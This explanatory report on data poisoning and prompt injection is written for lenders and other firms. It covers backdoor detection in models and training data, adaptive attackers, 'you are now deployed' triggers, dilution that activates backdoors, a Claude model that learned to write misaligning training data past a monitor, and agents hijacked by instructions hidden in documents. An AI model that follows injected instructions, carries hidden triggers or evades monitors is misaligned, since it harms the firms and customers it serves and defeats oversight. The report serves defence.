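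Another approach, which is much faster, examines the model's weights without running it. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describes a scanner that takes about a millisecond per model and was more than 97% accurate on its own benchmark. But Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on small models and with a reference set of similar models, and is much less effective on large, complex models.

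Weight scanners can also mistake an unusual training recipe for a backdoor. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the first version of the test flagged two of six clean models, both of which had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the weights were rescaled, the test raised no false alarms and still caught every backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) found that detectors struggled to identify backdoored models that had trained on the poison much more or much less intensively than in standard benchmarks.

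For language models, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for memorised pieces of poisoned training data. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 20%. If one in 1,000 of the models a firm considers were backdoored, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce more than ten false alarms for each backdoored model detected.

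A search may also find phrases related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor that a deployment marker activates. The search produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none activated the backdoor, so an auditor who only tried them out would have seen nothing wrong. Even if the auditor identifies the trigger, repairing the model may not be enough. Reese and colleagues conclude that existing methods can weaken a backdoor but can't guarantee its complete removal. Replacing the model is therefore safer if the firm can afford it.

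## Do audits still work when the attacker knows how they work?

Most published detection rates for training-data audits come from tests in which the attacker did not try to evade the audit. A dishonest broker has good reason to try, because a lender that notices the poison can throw out the whole file. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers had almost never tested the defences against an adaptive attacker. They had tested the vast majority only against older attacks that use false labels, and most tests used a simple, visible patch as the trigger. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about a fifth of the papers used the harder ImageNet.

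A defence may succeed against an old attack only because its developer chose settings that suit that attack. When Abad and colleagues reran selected defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse than in the published results.

### What a fair test requires

A lender could test an audit, or ask a vendor to, on a copy of its own table:

1. The defender fixes the method and all its settings, including the score at which it removes a record. The defender doesn't know how many records the attacker will poison or which customers the attack concerns.
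2. The attacker gets the defender's code and can run it as often as they like before submitting the poisoned records.
3. The defender runs the audit and trains a model on what is left.
4. The testers measure how much harm the attack did to that model, as well as how much of the poison the audit removed.
5. The testers repeat the procedure on a table without poison, to see what the audit costs when nobody is attacking.

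Many published tests fail the first condition. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) note that most defences for models that predict a number assume the defender knows the share of poisoned records. The fourth step matters because an audit with a high detection rate can leave enough poison for the attack to succeed, while one that misses most of the poison may still stop the attack, as Deep k-NN did on images. Papers often omit the fifth step, according to Abad and colleagues, and almost never report running time or memory use.

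A defence may survive a test only because the attacker was not good enough, so someone other than its developer should play the attacker, over several rounds. Forethought proposes holding the defence fixed while the attackers improve and gain more access, then holding the successful attack fixed while the defenders respond, and so on. It also suggests that companies keep the details of their filters private if attackers benefit a lot from practising against them. Secrecy may slow a real attacker down, but testers should still assume that the details have leaked.

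### Five filters and 3% contamination

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2022, first released in 2018) is an early test of this kind. It used five common filters. Two measured a record's distance from the average of its class, and the other three checked for a high loss, a departure from the main patterns in the data, or a lack of close neighbours. The attacker could add records equal to 3% of the clean data, and each filter then removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. Each filter therefore removed more records than the attacker could add, so it could have removed all the poison.

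These filters stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried. The researchers then designed attacks that took the filters into account. Even with the filters in place, these attacks raised the error of a linear spam classifier on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and raised the error on a set of film reviews from 12% to 29%. The attacks needed little computing power. One took 27 seconds on two processor cores to produce poison that raised the error on the emails to 17%.

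The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test data. When the attacker lacked the test data, the most effective attack on the emails still produced an error of 19%. Wrong guesses about the training procedure weakened the attack more. When the defender used a different loss function or training algorithm from the one the attacker expected, the filter that removes high-loss records significantly reduced the damage.

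Some datasets were also hard to attack. When a model had to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, a contamination rate of 30% raised its error by only 1.1 percentage points, or by 7.5 points after the attacker refined the poison over several rounds. The lender's table may be harder to attack than emails described by thousands of word counts, but the experiments included no loan data.

Ridge regularisation weakens backdoors in Granziol's analysis, but a stronger ridge penalty generally made the attacks of Koh and colleagues more harmful against the distance filter, because the restricted model was less able to fit both the clean records and the poison. A setting that helps a lender against one kind of poisoning may therefore not help against another.

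### Records that are harmful only together

Filters that check records one at a time are well suited to catching independent mistakes, such as typing errors. But an attacker chooses all the poisoned records together, so each can look normal while the group changes the model.

In the earlier example of 500 real and 500 invented drivers, an invented record can match a real one in every column, in which case a filter that scores records by their contents must give both the same score. Only the group's default rate is wrong, and the lender couldn't detect that without knowing from another source that the correct rate is 20%, not 10%.

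### Why no inspection can be complete

A planted pattern can have the same statistics as a genuine one, and an auditor sees only the data and the model trained on it. The auditor therefore has to assume something about how poisoned data differs from honest data, and an attack that violates this assumption can go undetected.

Suppose the lender's table contains 60 loans for beekeeping equipment, all repaid. Beekeepers may be reliable borrowers, or a broker may have invented all 60 loans so that later applicants can name the same purpose and get approved. If the rows are identical in the two cases, any procedure that uses only the table must give the same answer in both, so it either flags honest beekeepers or misses the attack.

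Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, demonstrated the first premise by adding hats to some of the cats in ImageNet and leaving the labels correct. The trained model then tended to classify other things as cats when they had hats on. A cat in a hat is a plausible picture, so it's unclear why a detector should flag it. The researchers also found triggers nobody had planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the whole picture as a tennis ball.

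Each family of defences avoids the problem by relying on an often unstated assumption. The table below uses the classification of Khaddaj and colleagues.

| What the defence assumes | Examples | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean records look different inside a trained network | Activation clustering, spectral signatures | The attacker designs poison whose representations overlap with those of clean records |
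| The trigger is small | Neural Cleanse | The trigger is large but looks natural, like a hat |
| Learning from the poison doesn't help the model with clean records | Some filters that look for incompatible groups of records | The poison has correct labels and is useful to learn from |
| Patterns shared by many honest records are enough for good predictions | Partition voting | The model also needs rare patterns, so splitting the data lowers its accuracy |

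*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, concludes that most training-time defences are still largely ineffective against poisoned data that looks statistically normal.

### How strong are the premises?

The first premise says only that poison *can* look genuine. An attacker also needs it to work, and this may give it away. Khaddaj and colleagues build a defence on this point by assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as the change in the model's output, on cases with that feature, when the training data contains one more example of it:

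strength at k examples = average output with k + 1 examples − average output with k examples

If the model's confidence that a new beekeeper will repay rises from 0.70 to 0.74 when an eleventh beekeeper is added to the ten in the training data, the strength at ten is 0.04. To illustrate this measure, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned version of CIFAR-10, though their detector uses an approximation that needs less computation. The detector worked against a range of standard backdoors.

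If a genuine pattern in the data is stronger than the planted one, this method removes the wrong records. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the genuine pattern would then make a better trigger than the attacker's. That gives the lender good reason to worry about the pattern, but not to delete the records of honest beekeepers.

The second premise allows the inspector to see the trained model as well as the data. This is of limited help when the model comes from a dishonest supplier. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays another company to train its loan classifier. They prove that the company could return a model that passes the bank's accuracy tests but approves any application that has been slightly altered in a way only the company knows.

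"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives separate results for two kinds of inspection, which can be illustrated by a bank auditing a model that a company trained for it. If the bank can only submit inputs, the company can hide a backdoor in any model, and finding a single input that reveals it would be as hard as forging a digital signature. If the bank can also examine the weights and the training data, the proof that the backdoor is undetectable covers two simple types of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. The company trains these models on the correct data with the correct algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Both results rest on standard but unproved assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer.

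A broker that supplies only data can't use these methods, because it doesn't control the training. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their strict sense, given that methods like spectral signatures can find some of them. For a bank that buys a model, they discuss remedies that don't depend on finding the backdoor:

- The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm. Such proofs take much more computation than the training, and they don't help if the bank also relies on the company to design the model.
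- It could train the model further on its own data, but some of the backdoors survive this.
- It could use randomised smoothing when it scores applications. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs, and the noise may ruin the model if the change is large.

The best reply to the second premise is that a lender can check more than the data and the model. Provenance records might show that all 60 beekeeping loans came from one broker, and the lender could then use bank payments to settle whether the borrowers exist, whatever their records look like. The argument therefore applies to inspecting the data's content and the model, but not to checking outside facts.

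A trusted set also supplies outside information. Suppose the lender has verified 100 drivers' loans and 20 of them defaulted. If the 10% default rate in the full table were right, the chance of 20 or more defaults would be about one in 500. But if the lender has verified only three beekeepers' loans and all three were repaid, it learns little, because that would happen about half the time even if a fifth of beekeepers defaulted.

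*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) warns that defences of this kind are sensitive to whether trusted data is available and representative, and that sophisticated attackers may imitate clean records. The lender must still assume that its verified loans are genuine and resemble the rest of its business. It can at least investigate that assumption with ordinary evidence, unlike an assumption about what an unknown attacker's poison looks like.

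A defender who knows how an attack works may still be unable to filter it out. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned fine-tuning data for language models survived eleven data-level defences, even though the researchers had given some of these defences details of the attack. Audits of the trained models sometimes detected a problem. Direct questioning raised an alarm in every test of the simpler version of the attack, but it also did so in 30% of tests on a clean model, and it performed much worse when the planted behaviour needed a trigger.

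### What filters still achieve

Incomplete filters can still be worth running, because there is good evidence that they stop careless attacks. The five filters of Koh and colleagues defeated all the older attacks, and two kinds of filter that failed in the 2026 experiments had found every poisoned record in a standard backdoor dataset. Real attackers often use crude methods, so many more people could successfully attack a lender without filters than one with them.

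Filters can also force an attacker to use weaker poison. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) describes a test in which the attacker knew exactly how the filter worked and poisoned 5% of the pictures. Many poisoned pictures escaped the filter, but these had faint triggers, and it caught most of the pictures with strong triggers.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the same trade-off in models that predict a number. Making poisoned records harder to detect reduces the effect of each one, so the attacker needs more of them. If a broker needed 1,000 conspicuous loans to poison the lender's model, and hiding them cut the effect of each to a quarter, the broker would need roughly 4,000 hidden ones. That is twice the number it normally supplies, and provenance records would show the increase. A filter is therefore more useful to a lender that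 also limits how much data it accepts from each supplier.

Adding the extra records may take the attacker very little effort, however. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give the example of industrial sensors that share the same weakness, so an attacker who can break into one can break into them all. An intruder in software that several of the lender's partners use would have a similar advantage, and no single partner's volume would need to rise. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' stealthy attacks got past existing defences without the attacker knowing which one was in use. These defences included TRIM, which had done well against attacks that aimed only for maximum damage. In some cases, the defended model did worse than one with no defence.

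BayesClean, a newly proposed defence, checks each record against the model's uncertainty about its prediction and can be used without knowing how many records are poisoned. It did better than earlier methods when the attack was stealthy and many records were poisoned.

A few defences have done well in tests against adaptive attackers. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) presents a defence that works because networks tend to learn poisoned pictures faster than clean ones. Its developers tested it against an attack they built to slow this learning. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked 99.99% of the time without the defence and never with it, and accuracy on clean pictures rose from 88.23% to 94.49%. This is stronger evidence than a test on old attacks, but an outsider might find a better attack than the developers did.

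*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* found that the success of published attacks depends heavily on the details of the test, and that existing methods may not work in realistic conditions. A broker who has never seen the lender's full table, model or filter settings would have to get many of these details right, usually with only one attempt per delivery. The broker can learn much more from each attempt if the lender tells its suppliers exactly which records it rejected and why.

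## What changes when a firm fine-tunes or deploys a language model?

A lender that builds its own credit model can at least list where its training table came from. It knows far less about a large language model, which it would normally rent or download from a supplier and then use to answer customers or read payslips. Untrusted text can reach such a system at four points:

- **Pretraining.** The supplier trains the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. Anyone who can publish a page can try to get into that collection, and the lender never sees it.
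- **Fine-tuning.** The lender trains the model further on its own examples, such as past chats with good replies. Contractors, brokers or other AI models may have written some of them.
- **Feedback.** Customers rate answers, and the lender or its supplier trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Some of the raters may be dishonest.
- **Documents.** While it answers, the model reads emails, uploaded payslips, web pages and passages from the firm's files.

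Bad text at any of the first three points is data poisoning, because it changes the model. A hostile document at the fourth point is an adversarial input, which leaves the model unchanged. An adversarial input can later become data poisoning, however. If the lender fine-tunes on last quarter's chats, a hostile message in one of them becomes a training example, even if the assistant ignored it at the time.

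### The 250-document result

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needs to control a certain share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Few attackers could place that many, and larger models would require even more.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, each linking a trigger phrase to gibberish.

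The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough for the attack to succeed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Fine-tuning, the stage the lender controls, followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave similar results.

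The number of poisoned documents needed to compromise a commercial assistant could differ from 250. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour of little use to a fraudster, and a backdoor that makes an agent take a particular action in a particular situation might need more documents. Models with 13 billion parameters are also far smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German, at a speed that varied with how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

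### What a fixed count does to filtering

If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, a firm can protect itself partly by collecting more. If it needs a fixed count, extra data doesn't help, and what matters about a filter is how many poisoned documents get past it:

poisoned documents left = N × (1 − c)

where N is the number the attacker plants and c is the share the filter catches. Suppose that 100 surviving documents do no harm, as in the experiment. Against an attacker who plants 250, the filter has to catch 60%. It has to catch 90% of 1,000 and 99% of 10,000. A supplier's promise to keep contamination below 0.01% would sound strict, but in a collection of 260 million documents it would allow up to 26,000 poisoned ones.

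When poisoned examples are rare, false alarms far outnumber correct ones, and they increase as the dataset grows. A larger dataset therefore gives the firm more to review without adding to the attacker's work.

The lender should likewise set its limits on suppliers as a number of examples rather than a percentage, so that they don't loosen as the set grows. A rule that no contractor may supply more than 2% of the fine-tuning examples allows 200 examples in a set of 10,000 and 2,000 in a set of 100,000.

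### Where the share still matters

Customer feedback may be an exception. In the usual method, people compare two answers, a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the language model is trained to write answers that the second model scores highly. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the comparisons failed to produce a universal backdoor, which would work on any harmful request.

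An attacker would then need to submit about 1,000 dishonest comparisons to carry out this attack on a lender that collects 20,000 a quarter. That would be hard if only verified customers could submit ratings, but much easier if anonymous visitors could too. An attacker with a narrower aim, such as making the assistant recommend one broker, might need a smaller share of the comparisons.

The evidence differs between stages of training, so a cautious firm would plan for a fixed number of poisoned examples in pretraining and fine-tuning data, and treat the 5% figure as a result about one attack on one kind of training.

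### Harmful data that looks harmless

Before fine-tuning, many developers use another model to flag harmful training examples. This catches obvious cases, but several studies from 2026 describe data that passed a screen, or contained nothing for a screen to find, and still made the trained model misaligned, meaning it behaved harmfully in situations the examples didn't cover.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, ran a test at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that deliberately favoured the attacker. They told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let it practise against a monitor similar to the ones the company uses in production. It succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. A real attacker would rarely get unlimited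 practice against the real monitor, which is only one of several defences at the company. But the result suggests that a firm is at risk if its only check is a screen that anybody can download, because attackers can practise on it freely.

Training data can also do harm when no attacker has tried to disguise it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes training sets that taught false facts in two versions, only one of which made the model misaligned. Two automatic screens flagged at most 2.25% of any set, although they flagged 76% to 99% of examples that gave openly bad medical or financial advice. A screen could have told the two versions apart by their wording, but nothing in the wording showed that one was dangerous.

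*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on records of AI agents doing tasks under harmless instructions. (An agent is a model that takes actions, such as sending an email, as well as writing text.) After fine-tuning, the model leaked data in 11.0% or 15.5% of tests, depending on which model had written the records, compared with 4.6% at baseline.

A model's writing may carry traces of its other tendencies. In an experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, a model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This happened only when both models had started from the same base model. A lender that uses one model to write training conversations for another should therefore find out whether the two share a base model, because reading the conversations may not reveal these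 traces.

These results shift some of the burden from checking the data to testing the trained model, for instance with the trigger searches described earlier.

### Why dilution can backfire

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which clean data made a backdoor appear. This matters to a firm that mixes a doubtful batch of examples into a much larger amount of data it trusts because it expects a smaller share to do less harm.

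In one experiment, researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else or no one. A copy trained only on the Michael lists, for as long as the copy trained on the mixture, never answered in German. Using twenty times as many Michael lists led to German in at most 4.0% of answers.

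The next table shows how often the trigger worked in four of their experiments.

| Planted behaviour | Trained on poison without matching clean data | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answering like somebody from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Classifying other handwritten digits as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

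In the last row, the training set stayed the same size, so the mixture had only a fifth as many poisoned examples as the undiluted set, but the model trained on it gave more than twice as many misaligned answers.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model could associate German with either. Training favours the task, which is the larger part of the input and so needs a smaller adjustment. Later questions don't involve number lists, and the German never shows. The clean lists contain the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the only thing the model can associate with it. The researchers express this as a formula for the share of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

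L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison exactly. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists associating the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

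Testing a supplier's data on its own would mislead the lender. Suppose a broker supplies 1,000 example chats, all of which open with the broker's name. The lender trains a trial model on those chats alone and finds nothing wrong, then mixes them with 20,000 of its own chats on the same subjects. Clean examples like the lender's own brought out the backdoor in the experiments, so the trial is no evidence about the mixture. The lender should test the model trained on the full mixture, using questions that contain each supplier's names and standard phrases.

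It could also remove such features before mixing. Clarke and colleagues propose this for templates and tags that identify a source but haven't tested it as a defence. However, removing the names from every example in the German experiment reduced the rate to 0% in all nine settings they tried.

Dilution doesn't always backfire. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the model never answered in German. The attack also needed about 500 poisoned examples, even with 100,000 clean ones. In an earlier study that Clarke and colleagues cite, taking a quarter of the data from a model without the unwanted trait almost stopped the trait from spreading. Apart from the digit classifier, their own evidence comes from two small models, and nearly all of it from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Nobody has shown the effect in pretraining or in full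 fine-tuning of a large model. But a firm that relies on dilution needs it to work every time, and can't tell beforehand whether it will.

### Instructions hidden in documents

In a prompt injection attack, someone gives a model instructions that conflict with what its developer or user wants. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines the indirect form as hiding those instructions in content that an agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a web page. For example, a payslip might contain an instruction for the lender's assistant to record a higher income, in text that no human reader would notice. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive the user's request and the document as one stream of text.

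Many firms also give their assistant a document store. For each question, a search program finds the best-matching passages and adds them to the model's input. An attacker who can write to the store doesn't need 250 documents, because the model reads the retrieved text directly, and a single page could affect the answer to every question for which it is retrieved. This attack is also easier to fix than poisoned training data, because deleting the page ends it without retraining. If the lender logs which passages went into each answer, it can trace a bad answer to its source far more easily than it could trace a bad credit decision to training records.

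A poisoned page can do harm without containing an instruction. If it misstates the fee for repaying a loan early, a lender's assistant will repeat the wrong fee even when it is working as designed. Training the model to ignore hidden instructions doesn't prevent this, so the lender still needs provenance records for the document store, including who may edit it.

The outside tools that agents load often have poor provenance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security, which sells security products, studied more than 540,000 software components. Prompt injection or manipulated tool descriptions appeared in 22% of the flagged MCP servers (programs that connect agents to tools and data). In 82% of cases, the first version Ox observed was already malicious, so a firm checking hashes would have had no clean earlier version to compare against.

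### Adversarial training against prompt injection

Developers apply the min-max idea to prompt injection too, with an automated attacker in place of the gradient search:

1. Give the agent a task, such as summarising an email, and let an attack program hide an instruction in the email.
2. Record whether the agent followed the hidden instruction. The attack program, usually a language model itself, uses the result to improve its next attempt.
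3. Collect the attacks that worked.
4. Retrain the agent on them, rewarding it for finishing the user's task and ignoring the planted one.
5. Attack the retrained agent again.

A limit ε defines which changes an attacker may make to a photograph. An attacker targeting a language-model agent may write anything that fits in the document the agent reads, and no search can cover more than a small part of the possible texts. The agent's resistance therefore depends on how varied the training attacks are.

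Retraining a model on a larger collection of attacks can give a weaker defence, according to a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, covered in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). One attack program produced 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another produced 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks known to be vulnerable. The most successful new attack hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the model trained on the smaller one in 11. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the attack programs kept producing reworded versions of a few tricks.

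The paper's method rewards the attack program for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks. The agent remained useful, completing 65% of ordinary tasks compared with 62% before. By contrast, a filter that discarded every suspicious document also discarded information the agent needed, and under one attack the agent finished only 16% of its users' tasks.

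### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) is the main source for recent success rates with a stated number of attempts. The first four rows below show its figures for indirect injection, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces. The last two rows come from a different and apparently harder test, in which an older model operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat took these figures from that model's February 2026 system card.

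| Model | Attack success on one attempt | Attack success within more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Muse Spark | Not reported | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control, with safeguards | Not reported | 57.1% within 200 |

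Of the other developers' models, Muse Spark was the most resistant. These comparisons come from a competitor's report, though the benchmark belongs to Gray Swan, an outside security firm.

Results depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6, which did badly at screen control, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 0% for Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 test scenarios. If those tests were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The article also cites OpenAI's statement that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

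An attack success rate depends as much on the method of counting as on the number of attempts. Anthropic reported that 1.4% of all attacks worked against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser with safeguards, where the attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, 4.7% of single attacks on the same model worked, but 63% of attackers who had 100 attempts succeeded. The tests differ in other ways too, but a buyer who saw only the 1.4% might think the agent would nearly always withstand a persistent attacker.

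*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 97.13% robustness to injected instructions in October. That would mean about 2.9% of attacks got through, but readers can't compare this with the older figures in the table without knowing the number of attempts.

### Thousands of pages

If each attack succeeds with probability p and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of k attacks succeeds is

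1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the lender's agent reads 5,000 pages a day and one page in 1,000 contains an attack. That is 1,825 attacks a year. If each attack has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, the lender should expect three or four successful attacks a year, and the chance of at least one is about 97%.

Real attacks aren't independent. For Opus 5, the formula predicts a 3.0% success rate within 15 attempts, while the measured rate was 2.0%. For Opus 4.6 at screen control, it predicts near-certain success after 30 attempts, yet in more than a fifth of cases all 200 attempts failed. Some tasks seem to be secure against almost any number of attempts, while attacks on others succeed early. The lender's yearly risk could therefore be lower than 97%, especially as benchmark attacks are probably stronger than most attacks the agent would face.

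The dependence can also work against the lender. An attacker who finds wording that works on this agent can put it in hundreds of payslips or web pages, and each copy's chance of success will be much higher than 0.2%. The lender might see no successful attacks for months and then many in one week. The damage from a successful attack depends on what the agent may do by itself. If it only drafts summaries for a loan officer, a hijacked summary is one more false document for the officer to catch, but if it can approve loans, the money may be paid out before anyone checks.

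## What do these defences cost, and what do firms and regulators do about them?

A defence is worth adopting if the attack losses it prevents in a year exceed what it costs in honest errors, computation and staff:

attacks × loss per attack × drop in success rate > honest cases × extra error rate × cost per error + computation + staff

In an invented example, a payments company handles a million honest transactions a year and faces 2,000 attempted frauds worth $400 each. Adversarial training would make its model misjudge an additional 1% of the honest transactions. Those 10,000 mistakes would cost $5 each in complaints and lost sales, or $50,000 in total. The share of frauds that succeed would fall from 60% to 25%, saving 2,000 × $400 × 0.35, or $280,000. The company would be $230,000 better off before paying for computation and staff.

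The company saves an average of $140 per attack ($400 × 0.35), so the defence breaks even at about 357 attacks a year. If computation and staff cost another $100,000, it breaks even at about 1,071 attacks.

The company may not know how many attacks it faces, because it often can't tell whether a blocked payment was a fraud or an honest purchase. But it can estimate the saving from just the fraud losses in its accounts and a test of how far the defence would reduce them. The 1,200 frauds that now succeed cost $480,000. The defence would prevent 35/60 of that, or 58%, which again comes to $280,000.

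The result depends heavily on how much each error on an honest customer costs. A customer whose card payment fails may try again, but a lender that refuses a good borrower loses the profit on a whole loan. At $50 per error, the same one-point increase in errors would cost $500,000, and the defence would lose money. An increase of one percentage point may also be optimistic. Robust CIFAR-10 models lost 7.6 points of clean accuracy on average under the usual limit. Even at $5 per error, a loss that large would cost the company $380,000, and the most it could accept is 5.6 points.

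Computing time is less of a concern for a firm that works with tables. In one comparison on images, adversarial training took ten times as long as ordinary training. At that ratio, a credit model that normally trains in ten minutes would take 100 minutes. Staff time can cost far more. At a hypothetical wage of $40 an hour, the 1,700 hours spent reviewing flagged records in the earlier pool of a million loans would cost $68,000. If the review were certain to stop a poisoning attack that would cost the lender $1 million, it would pay for itself only when the chance of such an attack was above 6.8% a year.

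The rule counts only the firm's own money, so it leaves out losses to applicants. An applicant whom the lender wrongly refuses may lose much more than the lender does.

### When attackers adapt

The 25% success rate applies to attackers who do not change their behaviour. The next table shows how the payments company's result changes if attackers adapt to the defence.

| What the attackers do | Share who succeed | Yearly saving | Result after $50,000 of honest errors |
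|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 25% | $280,000 | $230,000 gain |
| Find a better attack | 55% | $40,000 | $10,000 loss |
| Try up to three times instead of once | 58% | $17,500 | $32,500 loss |
| Give up | None | $480,000 | $430,000 gain |

Even excluding computation and staff costs, the defence saves more than it costs only while fewer than about 54% of attacks succeed. If attackers needed three months to find the better attack, the company would save $100,000 in the first year and only $40,000 in the second. A defence that is worth buying at first can therefore be a waste of money a year later, and the company won't notice unless it keeps testing with new attacks.

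The third row assumes that each try has an independent 25% chance of success and that attackers used to stop after one. If they would have tried three times even against the old model, 94% would have beaten it, and the defence would save about $286,000. In either case, limiting each attacker to one try would save the company another $262,500, and the limit is probably cheap to impose.

Attackers might give up if the defence made fraud unprofitable. Suppose each attempt costs a fraudster $150 and brings in $400 when it works. On average, an attempt makes $90 against the old model and loses $50 against the new one. Kireev and colleagues' utility-bounded training is based on the same reasoning. Some fraudsters would presumably attack another way, such as through the training data, which adversarial training doesn't protect.

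### What firms do

Early surveys found that firms were worried about the security of their AI systems but unprepared to protect them. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important to the business, but only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 lacked the right ones. Ten organisations said poisoning would hurt them most, more than named any other attack, and only two named adversarial inputs.

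Many of the security analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow already resisted manipulation. Organisations that rented machine learning as a service tended to leave the problem to the provider. Ten of the 28 organisations specialised in cybersecurity and only two were banks, so ordinary businesses were probably less prepared than this group.

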